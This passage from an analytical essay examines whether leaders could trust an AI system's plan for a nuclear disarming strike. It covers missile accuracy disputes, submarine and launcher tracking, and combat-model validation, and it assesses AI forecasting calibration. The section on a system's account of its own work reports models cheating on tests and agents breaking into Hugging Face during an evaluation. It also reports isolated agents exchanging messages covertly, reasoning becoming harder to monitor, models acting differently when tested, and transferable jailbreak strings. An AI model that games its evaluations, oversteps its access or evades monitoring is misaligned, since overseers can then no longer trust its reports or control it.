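Bunn and Tsipis thought a planner could say only that the attack would probably destroy between 50 and 90% of the force. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff were citing 70 to 75% at the time. Bunn and Tsipis called it "grotesquely misleading" to quote such results to two significant figures without mentioning the uncertainty.

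They also explained how an attacker could overcome most of these doubts. If Soviet missiles became twice as accurate, the same attack would destroy more than 80% of the silos even with some fratricide and unfavorable errors, because a weapon with accuracy to spare can still destroy its target despite an error of 10 or 20%. They expected this improvement by the late 1980s or the 1990s. Test records therefore best support the part of a modern plan that destroys silos whose missiles are still inside when the warheads arrive.

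### The dispute over bias

Some errors vary at random from one missile to the next. Across a large attack these average out. If each of the 1,000 silos had an independent 72% chance of destruction, luck alone would seldom change the share destroyed by more than three percentage points. Other errors affect many missiles in the same way. If a survey places a missile field 20 metres too far south, warheads aimed at that field will on average land 20 metres too far south. Mistakes about the Earth's gravity or the winds over the target can also make many warheads miss in the same direction.

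As Bunn and Tsipis point out, an attack with 2,000 warheads therefore tests the random errors 2,000 times but tests an error shared by the whole force only once. A shared bias of less than about 100 metres makes little difference, since their half-megaton warhead would destroy a silo from 300 metres away. But in the table, a bias of 280 metres cuts the result from 72% to 50%.

Test flights can reveal the bias on the test range, but in a war the missiles would take a different route. In the New York Review of Books article, the physicist Richard Garwin, a former presidential science adviser, noted that the Americans fired their test missiles from east to west and the Soviets from west to east, but that both would fire north in a war. The bias changed each time engineers fired a new model, or an old one over a slightly different range, and nobody had ever calculated the change beforehand. Bunn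 and Tsipis add that most Soviet test flights covered 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime flights would cover nearly 10,000, and that the air over Kwajalein is among the calmest in the world.

In 1974 James Schlesinger, then US defence secretary, told a Senate subcommittee that neither side could acquire a high-confidence first strike, because neither could know how accurate its missiles would be in a real war. He said American counterforce capability "goes to the dogs very quickly" if accuracy falls at all.

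In 1980 a colonel in the Pentagon's office for strategic systems replied that gravity and the atmosphere were unimportant "if we have done our homework right". He had some grounds for saying so, because satellites had already provided reasonably precise gravity data for the polar routes. But neither side of the argument could settle it without firing missiles at the Soviet Union. The Air Force also had a stake in the answer. The Navy's missiles could already threaten cities, so the Air Force's claim to a special role rested on having missiles accurate enough to hit silos. Holland and Hoover studied the debate over the MX, a new American missile. They found that bias, a systematic error in where warheads land, became prominent only in 1981 and 1982, very late in the debate.

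The sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined the dispute in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of missile guidance. He asks whether any technical sphere is "genuinely insulated from politics" (quoted in Loukissas, *Reading Response*, 2006). MacKenzie argues that a test is evidence about war only for people who accept that it resembles war closely enough, and a critic can always point to another difference. He also describes a "certainty trough". The people who produce test results know the results' weaknesses, and the weapon's opponents distrust the results. Doubt is lowest among supporters who rely on results they did not produce. A president hearing about an AI-designed strike could easily be in that last group, and so could the official giving the briefing.

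Newer technology has weakened Garwin's particular objection. The Trident II submarine missile corrects its course in flight by sighting a star, and satellites have since measured the Earth's gravity in much more detail. But he identified a more general difficulty, which is that a condition no test has reproduced may affect every weapon at once.

### A shared error among a hundred targets

Suppose a plan has 100 targets and each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its target. The attacker can send several warheads at each target. The table shows the chance of destroying all 100, first if every miss is independent and then if all misses come from one shared error, such as a faulty gravity map.

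| Warheads per target | Independent misses | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 90% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.0% | 90% |

With one warhead per target, a shared error gives better odds of complete success than independent misses, because the attacker needs to be lucky only once instead of 100 times. But extra warheads cannot improve the odds when the error is shared. With four warheads per target, a failed attack usually leaves one target standing if misses are independent, but all 100 if the error is shared.

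Real plans contain both kinds of error. If there is a 5% chance of a common-cause failure that defeats every weapon, extra warheads cannot raise the chance of complete success above 95%. This limit may not show in test records. A hundred successful flights along one route test the rocket engines a hundred times, but engineers learn little from them about gravity or weather elsewhere.

### Submarines and mobile launchers

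A navy can practise finding submarines by hunting its own. Analysts can later compare the search results with the submarine's logged positions to count the misses as well as the detections. For decades, the US Navy has looked for ways to detect its own missile submarines, mainly to protect them. The results would apply only partly to a rival's boats, which make different sounds and patrol different waters.

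Trials against the rival's submarines are more realistic but harder to score. A navy can follow a boat out of port, as American crews did during the Cold War, but if the navy loses contact, it may never learn where the boat went. Its records will also omit any boats it never detected. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says nuclear-powered submarines can be so hard to detect that they sometimes collide underwater. He also cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who considered many possible measures and countermeasures and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

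Locating mobile launchers gives an AI system its best opportunity to build a track record. The system could predict where each launcher was at noon, and analysts could compare the prediction with a satellite image taken soon afterwards. They could repeat this thousands of times without alarming the rival. If the system assigned 90% confidence to each of a thousand locations and about 900 were correct, it would be well calibrated, at least for launchers the satellite could see.

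Estimating how many launchers the system missed is harder, but biologists face a similar problem when they count fish. They mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose two kinds of sensor each find 80 launchers, and 64 of these are found by both. The second sensor has found 80% of what the first found, so it probably finds about 80% of all launchers, which puts the total at about 100. Together the sensors have found 96, so they have missed about four.

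This works only if the sensors miss different launchers for unrelated reasons. If another 20 launchers are in tunnels that neither sensor can see into, the sensors' counts will not change and the estimate will still be 100, although the true total is 120. The rival has every reason to put launchers in places like these, or to build decoys designed to fool the AI.

Even a correct location soon goes out of date. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that an attacker must track a launcher or submarine long enough for a weapon to reach it. The peacetime record may also come mostly from launchers in or near their garrisons. In a crisis, crews would move the launchers to positions they might never have used before, and the attacker would need to find them there.

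### Networks the attacker has never seen whole

Cyber planners can build a copy of the rival's command network and attack it as often as they like. They can learn whether the malware runs on a particular version of the software, how quickly it spreads and whether it crashes the machines too early.

A replica of the rival's network will lack any part that the attacker does not know about. Suppose the rival can send a launch order by 20 routes and the attacker has discovered 19. The malware may block all 19 in every trial on the replica, but in the real attack the order would go out by the twentieth. A thousand more trials would give the same false assurance. The missing route might not be electronic. No attack on British communications could stop a submarine commander from opening the prime minister's letter, which is already on board.

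Replicas are most useful when the attacker can obtain the same equipment the target uses. The makers of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010, reportedly rehearsed on centrifuges of the same type. Even so, Stuxnet seems to have destroyed only about a tenth of the machines at the site, over months, and it spread to computers around the world. That was enough to disrupt Iran's program for a time, but malware used in a disarming strike would have to work within minutes, on the first attempt, against officers trained to keep communicating when equipment fails.

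The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, which is about missile defence, argues that software becomes reliable only when people use it in real operations and fix the errors that appear. Even a slight change in conditions may expose new errors. Missile defence operators can at least run their own software every day, whereas an attacker's malware has to work in conditions that the rival controls and can change at any time.

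The attacker could plant the malware early and have it send back signals. These would confirm that the attacker still had access, but not that the malware could stop a launch order. Each signal would also give the rival another chance to discover the malware.

### From good parts to a good plan

Suppose four parts of the plan must all succeed and each has a 99% chance of success. If their failures are independent, the plan has a 96.1% chance of success.

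The parts of a strike can also interfere with one another, even if every weapon has passed its own tests. Fratricide appears only when many warheads arrive together, so single test flights would not reveal it. Bunn and Tsipis describe a timing problem from the Cold War. Only Soviet submarine missiles could arrive quickly enough to catch American bombers on the ground, but they were too inaccurate to destroy silos. Explosions at the bomber bases would therefore have warned the silo crews more than 15 minutes before the slower land-based missiles arrived.

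A careful planner, or an AI system, can find a conflict like this on paper. Full rehearsals matter because they can reveal conflicts that nobody thought to look for. Suppose the attacker could hold full rehearsals, each an independent trial under realistic conditions. If the plan failed 1% of the time, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 299. Planners would therefore need 299 straight successes to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below 1%. At ten trials a year, this would take about 30 years. The fearful leader in the earlier example, who needs only an 89.1% chance of success, would need 26 straight successes at the same confidence level.

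There have been no full trials, so trial results cannot rule out any failure rate, however high. This does not make failure likely. A planner can reasonably draw on physics, component tests and earlier military operations, much as engineers can assess a new bridge before anyone drives over it. But the planner's confidence then depends on arguments about how well those sources apply to the strike. Someone without such information, who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, would give the first trial a 50% chance of success and would need to see 98 straight successes before giving the next trial a 99% chance.

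### Simulated wars

An AI system could simulate the plan a million times overnight, varying the weather, the rival's alert level and the number of missile failures. Those runs could reveal weaknesses in the plan, but they would not test any assumption that the system did not vary.

The American military had trouble validating combat models long before modern AI. Davis and Blumenthal (1991) argue in *The Base of Sand Problem*, a RAND paper, that the Defense Department's approach to these models was "fatally flawed". They drew on a workshop of scientists who had built and used such models. The paper covers conventional forces, not nuclear exchanges, but models of conventional war should be easier to validate because they can be checked against many past battles.

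They found that organizations seldom checked their models properly and spent little on evidence about how combat works. An organization might accept a new model because it produced the same results as the old one faster, or because its results matched a senior officer's impressions. Some war games limited the speed of Soviet units to what Western officers thought possible, although the Soviet army's own standards were more ambitious. When NATO asked in 1989 for the smallest force that could still defend its front, analysts gave answers from 15 to 45 divisions, at first without discussing the uncertainty or acknowledging the disagreement. A year later, when the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most of the models in use dealt almost entirely with American forces on the defensive.

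More detailed models were not necessarily better. They needed more numbers that nobody had measured, and they often predicted losses far higher than any in history. Davis and Blumenthal also note that the raw ratio of forces had historically borne no relation to who won a battle. Models could account for the results by including terrain, preparation and training, but analysts might not know some of these values before a battle, so the models could explain past battles better than they could predict the next one. An AI system trained on past wars could have the same weakness, and its ability to reproduce those wars would be little evidence that it could predict the outcome of a disarming strike.

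Davis and Blumenthal doubted that "validation" was the right word, because it might suggest a certainty that military science could not provide. They wanted officials to treat models more as a way to explore possibilities and organize what they knew than as a source of answers. This approach would also suit an AI planner, which could use a simulation to find the assumptions on which success depends. A government could then look for evidence about those assumptions.

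A RAND analyst had already made this complaint in 1975, calling for a major shift of talent from building models to basic empirical work, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017). Some researchers did try to validate their models. In 1996 the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, tested one of its models against 76 battalion-level engagements, dating from the First World War to the decades after the Second. But when Davis and Blumenthal returned to the subject with Gaver in *Combat Modeling Issues*, they complained that many discussions of the next generation of models had still not converged and were too often about labels.

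Nobody can compare models of a nuclear exchange with real ones, as the Dupuy Institute did for battalions, because no nuclear exchange has happened. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985) surveyed more than 40 models of a Soviet-American exchange and found "enormous variability" in estimates of how well an attack on the other side's missiles would succeed. It attributed this to doubts about how reliable and accurate missiles would be when hundreds flew at once, and about whether the victim would launch on warning. Later work still depends on simulation. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* describes a study that modelled missile accuracy and blast effects to estimate how many of America's 400 silos would survive a Russian attack.

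### Trusting what nobody has tested whole

Governments sometimes rely on weapons without a full test. After the United States halted explosive nuclear tests in 1992, its weapons laboratories continued to certify warheads using a method that became known as quantification of margins and uncertainties. For each step in a warhead's operation, the laboratories estimate how far its expected performance exceeds the minimum needed (the margin, M) and how wrong that estimate might be (the uncertainty, U). They want M divided by U to be comfortably above 1.

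Suppose a warhead's fission stage must release at least 7 units of energy to set off the fusion stage, and designers expect it to release 10, give or take 1.5. The margin of 3 is twice the uncertainty, so the warhead passes. If ageing lowered the expected release to 8, the margin would be only 0.67 times the uncertainty, and the laboratory would have to act. A government that accepts this reasoning for a warhead might ask why it should not accept it for an AI's war plan.

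One reason is that the laboratories had data from more than 1,000 American explosive tests, including tests of the designs they were certifying. They also still take warheads apart for inspection and study plutonium in experiments too small to cause a nuclear explosion. Theory alone was less dependable. According to Bunn and Tsipis, a new Minuteman III warhead produced much less explosive power than its designers had predicted in its first three tests, and reached full power in the fourth only after they changed the design. People also have to judge what the data mean. MacKenzie (1995) used interviews at Los Alamos, Livermore and Aldermaston, the British weapons laboratory, to examine how much of a designer's knowledge is personal and comes from practice. An AI planner would have no experienced designers of disarming strikes to learn from.

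The more important difference is that a rival can adapt to defeat the attack. Warhead plutonium ages, but not in response to the laboratory's calculations. Suppose an AI system calculates that its missiles will arrive in 12 minutes and that the rival needs 20 minutes to launch. The margin is 8 minutes, and with an uncertainty of 5 minutes, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 1.6. If the rival secretly gives its field commanders permission to launch, and so cuts its time to 10 minutes, the margin becomes minus 2 minutes. Leitenberg gives an example of a slower change: a missile that could probably destroy a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch probably could not if the owner strengthened the silo to 2,000.

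The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima is a more striking precedent, because the United States used that design in war without ever having exploded one. A gun inside the bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, and together they were large enough to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Scientists at Los Alamos were confident that it would work because they had fired the gun with harmless material, measured how uranium behaved close to the point of a chain reaction, and dropped dummy bombs from aircraft. They also had very little enriched uranium to spare for a test. The plutonium bomb had a much more complicated design, in which explosives had to squeeze the core evenly from all sides, and they tested it in New Mexico in July 1945.

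Hiroshima shows that evidence about parts can justify confidence in the whole when the mechanism is simple, the margins are large and nobody is trying to interfere. A disarming strike would involve many mechanisms, and the rival would be trying to defeat them. A dud at Hiroshima would also have been less dangerous than a failed disarming strike. It would have wasted scarce uranium and might have handed it to Japan, but Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. D in the earlier formula was therefore small, so American leaders could have accepted a much lower chance of success than leaders considering a disarming strike could.

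A successful test of one part of an operation does not show that the rest will work. Engineers had shown in New Mexico that the design used in the Nagasaki bomb would explode, but they had not tested whether a bomber crew could find its aiming point through cloud, and the bomb landed well off target.

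## Studies of AI systems: whether a machine's stated confidence can be checked

A government that cannot rehearse the strike can still check the AI planner's record. The planner would have made many earlier predictions, and analysts could compare the probabilities it gave with what happened. This comparison and component tests are the main evidence a leader could have about r, the chance that the picture behind the forecast is sound.

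### What calibration measures

A forecaster is well calibrated if events rated at 70% happen about 70% of the time. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), gives the example of 100 events that a model rates at 70%. If only 60 occur, the model is overconfident by ten percentage points. Researchers group forecasts with similar probabilities, measure this gap for each group and average the gaps to get the expected calibration error.

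A well-calibrated forecaster is not necessarily useful. Suppose 50 of 100 events will happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help tell the events apart. A second forecaster gives half the events a 90% chance and the rest a 10% chance. If 45 of the first group and 5 of the second happen, this forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but far more informative. The two can be compared using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and the first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second 0.09.

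But the Brier score barely penalizes the errors that matter most for a disarming strike. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². Stating 99% when the true probability is 95% adds only 0.0016. The calm leader in the earlier example, who needs 99%, would launch at the stated probability but not at the true one. A system could rank first on a leaderboard and still make this error regularly.

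Counting failures works better. Suppose a system gives each of 100 independent events a 99% chance of happening. If 99% is correct, there is a 74% chance that at most one event fails to happen. If the true figure is 95%, that chance is only about 4%. A hundred such forecasts would therefore usually be enough to reveal the overconfidence, provided they resembled the forecast the leader cares about.

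### How well AI systems now forecast

The usual human standard for forecasting is the superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on dataset questions, drawn from sources such as share prices and records of armed conflict, and market questions, drawn from prediction platforms. According to Epoch AI, a research organization, the test adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty and converts them to a scale on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

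In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. A test for a difference in accuracy between this system and the superforecasters gave p = 0.41, far above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

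Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters took part only once, in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The humans and the machines also answered different questions, so the result depends on how scores were adjusted for question difficulty. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that the humans worked under severe time pressure and that developers now know where the dataset questions come from. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the Forecasting Research Institute also says that its own extrapolation grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

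Dominus (2026) found a problem more relevant to a nuclear strike. On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. By August 2026 it had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. A system that starts from a market price benefits from the judgement of everyone who has traded. Nobody trades on whether a disarming strike would work, so an AI planner would have no market price to start from.

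The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the outdated baseline by giving people and AI bots the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, and the bots did not see their answers. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions and compared the team's combined forecasts with the professionals'. The team scored −1.25 per question (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal accuracy. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a smaller gap the following season.

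| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The best human forecasters still have an edge as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. But in September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal contest, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

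A president's advisers could therefore no longer dismiss a probability just because a machine produced it. They would have to explain why success on these questions might not carry over to a strike.

### From ordinary questions to a strike

Many market questions are about one-off events, such as whether a particular company will go public by a certain date, yet analysts can still score them as a group. The uniqueness of a disarming strike is therefore not enough to explain why a machine's stated confidence in it could not be checked.

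A better reason is that the strike forecast is conditional, a prediction of what would happen if the government attacked. Most tournament questions are unconditional. In spring 2026, for example, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based partly on conversations with experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse. The experts expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best people.

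Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what the attack would cause. If most past surprise attacks succeeded, that may be partly because governments tend to launch them when the odds look good, and an attack ordered for other reasons might do worse. To study this, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and compare the results. Planners could do the same with a simulated nuclear strike, but the results would depend on the simulation's assumptions.

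Good forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened and then adjust. Metaculus tells its bots to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This habit works well on ordinary questions but can fail when a technology has no precedent. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they saw only a 5% chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. A planner with the same habit might underrate the attacker's new sensors or a new countermeasure.

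The biggest difference is that the rival wants the forecast to be wrong. Suppose a system correctly identifies 99% of launchers in satellite images and misses only the 1% parked under one type of bridge. If the rival learns this and moves every launcher under such bridges, the success rate falls to zero, even though the system has not changed and its past record is still accurate.

### A system's account of its own work

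A leader would also depend on what the system reported about its own work, such as which checks it had run and whether the plan had passed them. Recent evaluations give reasons for caution. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that its estimate of the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the model's cheating. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 tests, 20 of them by exploiting flaws in the tests. An evaluator who notices can report 60 or 80, depending on the scoring rule, but one who does not will report 80.

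Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that some AI systems already knowingly break rules to obtain a reward. Part of their evidence is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored.

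A similar problem could affect a strike planner whose developers rewarded it for plans that succeeded in simulation. If the simulated radar had a blind spot that the real radar did not, training would favor plans that used the blind spot. The system could then accurately report that its plan had passed every simulated trial.

A system can be overconfident even without cheating. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans, each with a true 80% chance of success. Its estimates are right on average, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The plan that looks best will then typically have an estimate of about 96%, because the highest estimate is likely to be one that erred upward. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Correcting for it requires knowing how large the errors tend to be, which is one of the hardest things to know about a strike that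 nobody has attempted.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating or guesswork. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. If this continues, the systems most capable of planning a strike may also be among the hardest to check in this way. Rendall and colleagues add that advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result.

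### Decoys, false data and planned deception

*Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), by Edward Geist, who proposed the "fog of war machine", examines what happens when the side that is hiding also has AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani summarizes Geist as arguing that AI could optimize military deception enough to offset apparent gains in finding targets.

Decoys can do this in two ways. Suppose a rival has 100 mobile launchers and 400 decoys. The attacker's system correctly labels 95 of the launchers and mistakes 20 of the decoys for launchers, so about 83% of the vehicles it labels as launchers are real. If the rival improves the decoys until half of them fool the system, the figure falls to 32%. An attacker with enough warheads could still hit all 295 vehicles labeled as launchers, but the five launchers that the system mistook for decoys would survive. To be sure of destroying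 those five, the attacker would have to hit all 500 vehicles, and would still miss any launcher disguised as an ordinary truck.

The defender could use AI to design better decoys. It could photograph its launchers and decoys from its own satellites, run the images through recognition software, and try thousands of paint schemes and parking arrangements to find those that work best. Because it could do this on its own territory without alarming anyone, the defender can test its deception much more fully than the attacker can test the strike.

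The defender does not know exactly what software the attacker uses, but a deception that fools one model may also fool others. Rendall and colleagues' evidence on adversarial manipulation includes a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues, who found strings of text that defeated the safeguards of publicly available language models. Many of these strings also worked on models from other companies. This shows that an adversary can sometimes attack a model without having access to it, though the study tested chatbots and does not show that a painted truck would fool a military satellite system.

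Deception could also target the people who use the system. The retired American general Jack Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that a rival could fabricate audio or video of leaders during a crisis, or use language models to produce disinformation that distorts warning indicators or internal military messages. An AI planner might treat some of this material as evidence of what the rival was about to do. But a rival that made itself look more dangerous than it was could provoke the strike it feared.

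Winter-Levy mentions another of Geist's arguments, that some of the problems involved in finding every weapon may be computationally intractable, or too large for any computer to solve, even with extremely advanced AI. Suppose 100 launchers and 100 identical-looking decoys enter a network of tunnels and later come out of different exits. There are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to divide the 200 vehicles into launchers and decoys. A system that could tell launchers from decoys, perhaps from the depth of their tyre tracks, would not have to check them all. But if the sensors recorded no difference, no system could identify the launchers from that data, however intelligent it was. The attacker would have to gather better data or hit all 200 vehicles.

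Winter-Levy agrees that the problems are very hard but is not sure he would go as far as Geist. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon also argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, by contrast, write that a superintelligence would have powers traditionally attributed to gods. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

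That comparison is a good reason not to assume that today's countermeasures would work. But it does not help a president decide whether to believe the system, because someone who cannot imagine how it identifies the decoys also cannot tell whether it has done so. Even if Geist is wrong that deception would succeed, a small chance that it had worked could be enough to deter the attack.

### A long record of confirmed predictions

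A government might still come to trust a system that had often been right about difficult predictions. Suppose it had given each of a hundred unprecedented operations, such as first flights of new spacecraft and raids on defended sites, a 99% chance of success, and 99 had succeeded. That would be much better evidence than a record of predicting car sales, and a leader should take it into account.

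The most relevant part of the record would probably be small. If only ten of the hundred operations had faced a capable state trying to deceive the system, ten successes out of ten would be weak evidence for a 99% success rate, because a system that succeeds against such opponents 80% of the time would have an 11% chance of succeeding in all ten.

The record also covers only one version of the system. Developers release new models every few months, so the most capable model usually has the shortest record. One way to lengthen that record is to give a new model only the information available at some past date and ask it to predict what happened next. Hindustan Times reports that start-ups already use this method to improve their forecasters. The test questions for a military planner could come from old operations and exercises. The method fails if the model has learned the outcomes from its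 training data. To avoid this problem, *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four leading models on 104 football matches, all played after the models' training data ended.

An adversary could also help build a misleading record. During the Second World War, the British double agent Juan Pujol, code-named Garbo, sent German intelligence a large amount of true information that was harmless or arrived late. He even warned of the Normandy landings, but too late to be useful. Three days after the landings began, he reported that they were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans believed him and kept strong forces there. A nuclear state that suspected a rival's AI was tracking its launchers could hide a few and let the AI track the rest for years, so that the AI had an excellent record on those launchers.

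### Agreement between independent systems

Leaders could ask several AI systems to judge the plan separately, but models that nearly always agree provide much less evidence than the same number of independent opinions. In the World Cup benchmark, the four models chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches. This is not necessarily a sign of shared mistakes, since good forecasters should often pick the same favorite. The models' accuracy differed by no more than about three percentage points, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market.

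Metaculus found that combining systems helped only up to a point. In spring 2026 the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse, and Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08. This may be mainly because the larger teams included weaker bots, so the result does not directly measure shared error. It does show that a government should not trust a plan more just because more systems endorse it.

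The systems may also draw on the same information. The bot that won the spring tournament and Metaculus's own leading bots all used the news service AskNews. Different strike-planning systems would probably receive the same satellite images and intercepted messages, and a false report in that material could mislead all of them. Shanahan describes how one AI system's output can shape an intelligence assessment without anyone recording its role. If a second system later receives that assessment and reaches the same conclusion, it may seem to confirm the first system's output when it is only repeating it.

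Suppose a leader thinks there is a 90% chance that the picture behind the plan is sound. Several models then check it and all approve. For simplicity, assume they always approve a sound picture. Some faulty pictures get past every model, and each model independently has a 10% chance of approving any other faulty picture. The table shows how confident the leader should then be that the picture is sound.

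| Share of faulty pictures that fool every model | One model approves | Three approve | Ten approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 99.99% | More than 99.99% |
| 10% | 97.9% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.7% |

Approval by three models is strong evidence if the models never share a mistake, but approval by ten adds almost nothing to approval by one if half of all faulty pictures would fool every model. A government could reduce this overlap by using models from different developers and giving them different evidence, such as images for one and intercepted messages for another. It would also have to prevent the models from communicating. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

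Disagreement between systems may be more useful than agreement because it shows analysts where to look. For example, one system might mark a barn as a possible launcher site when two others do not. Cross-checking can correct many errors before a strike, but it does not reveal a mistake that every system makes.

### Proofs of the parts

Mathematical proof offers a different kind of assurance, because a program called a proof assistant can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. An AI system could produce a proof too long for anyone to read, and a much simpler program could still confirm that each step was valid. People would only have to understand the statement it proved and trust the checking program. A leader could therefore rely on a result for some parts of a plan without anyone following how the system reached it.

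Planners could use this method to show that no two warheads would arrive close enough to interfere with each other, given their stated speeds and routes. They could also show that every target on a list had at least two warheads assigned, or use it to check software. In 2009 researchers announced a proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, matched its specification. Their proof assumed the hardware worked as described.

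A proof about a strike would rest on much less certain assumptions. Suppose planners prove that a launcher seen ten minutes ago is still within ten kilometres of that spot, assuming it cannot travel faster than 60 kilometres an hour. They would have to search about 314 square kilometres. If a better engine lets the launcher reach 90 kilometres an hour, it could be up to 15 kilometres away, in an area of about 707 square kilometres. The proof would still be logically valid, but the launcher may escape because the assumption about its speed was wrong. Winter-Levy mentions faster launchers as one of the simple measures a defender could take.

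Proof can therefore remove errors of logic and arithmetic, which would be valuable in a plan with thousands of steps, and force planners to state their assumptions precisely. It cannot show whether the list of launchers is complete, which planners must judge from intelligence.

### Explanations that experts can check

Modern AI forecasters can explain their reasoning in ordinary language, and an expert can often check an answer that would have been very hard to find. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,633 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is correct. Parts of a strike plan can be checked in the same way. Someone can look for a launcher reported to be in a particular barn, and engineers can test a suspected flaw in a radio on another radio of the same type.

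An explanation is less useful for checking the claim that the system has missed nothing. It could show how the system searched, but the expert would still have to judge whether the search was good enough to find whatever the rival had hidden.

The size of the plan is another obstacle. If one of its 1,000 steps was faulty and experts had time to check only 100 at random, they would have a 90% chance of missing the fault. They could do better by concentrating on the steps most likely to fail, but if they couldn't understand the plan, they might depend on the system to identify those steps.

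Experts may also find an explanation convincing for the wrong reasons. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), which Rendall and colleagues cite, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The study covered persuasion in general, not technical advice to military experts, who might be harder to sway. Still, an expert's belief in the plan would be weaker evidence if the system that wrote the explanation was very good at persuading people.

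One response is to have a second AI system look for faults in the plan and let experts judge the dispute. Some of the best forecasting systems already have models from different companies debate the answer. A critic could point to one doubtful assumption in a plan of 1,000 steps, and experts could then investigate that assumption without having to understand the rest of the plan. If the critic found nothing, experts would still have to decide whether the plan was sound or the critic had missed the same fault as the planner.

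## Survey experiments and war games: how people respond to odds and to machine advice

Even if a forecast passed every available check, the people who could order the strike would have to decide whether to trust it. No researcher has put that choice to a sitting head of government. Instead, researchers have given simpler choices to members of the public, military cadets and security officials, or asked groups to play a government in an imaginary crisis. The results are useful evidence of how people react to stated odds and to advice from a machine, although the participants' decisions put no real cities at risk.

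### A strike with stated odds

The closest study to this question is *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea?* (Haworth, Sagan and Valentino, 2019), which surveyed a representative sample of 3,000 Americans. Each person read an invented news story in which North Korea had resumed testing a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to the continental United States. Officials in Washington were considering a large air strike to destroy North Korea's nuclear capabilities first. Randomly assigned groups read versions with different odds, weapons and expected deaths.

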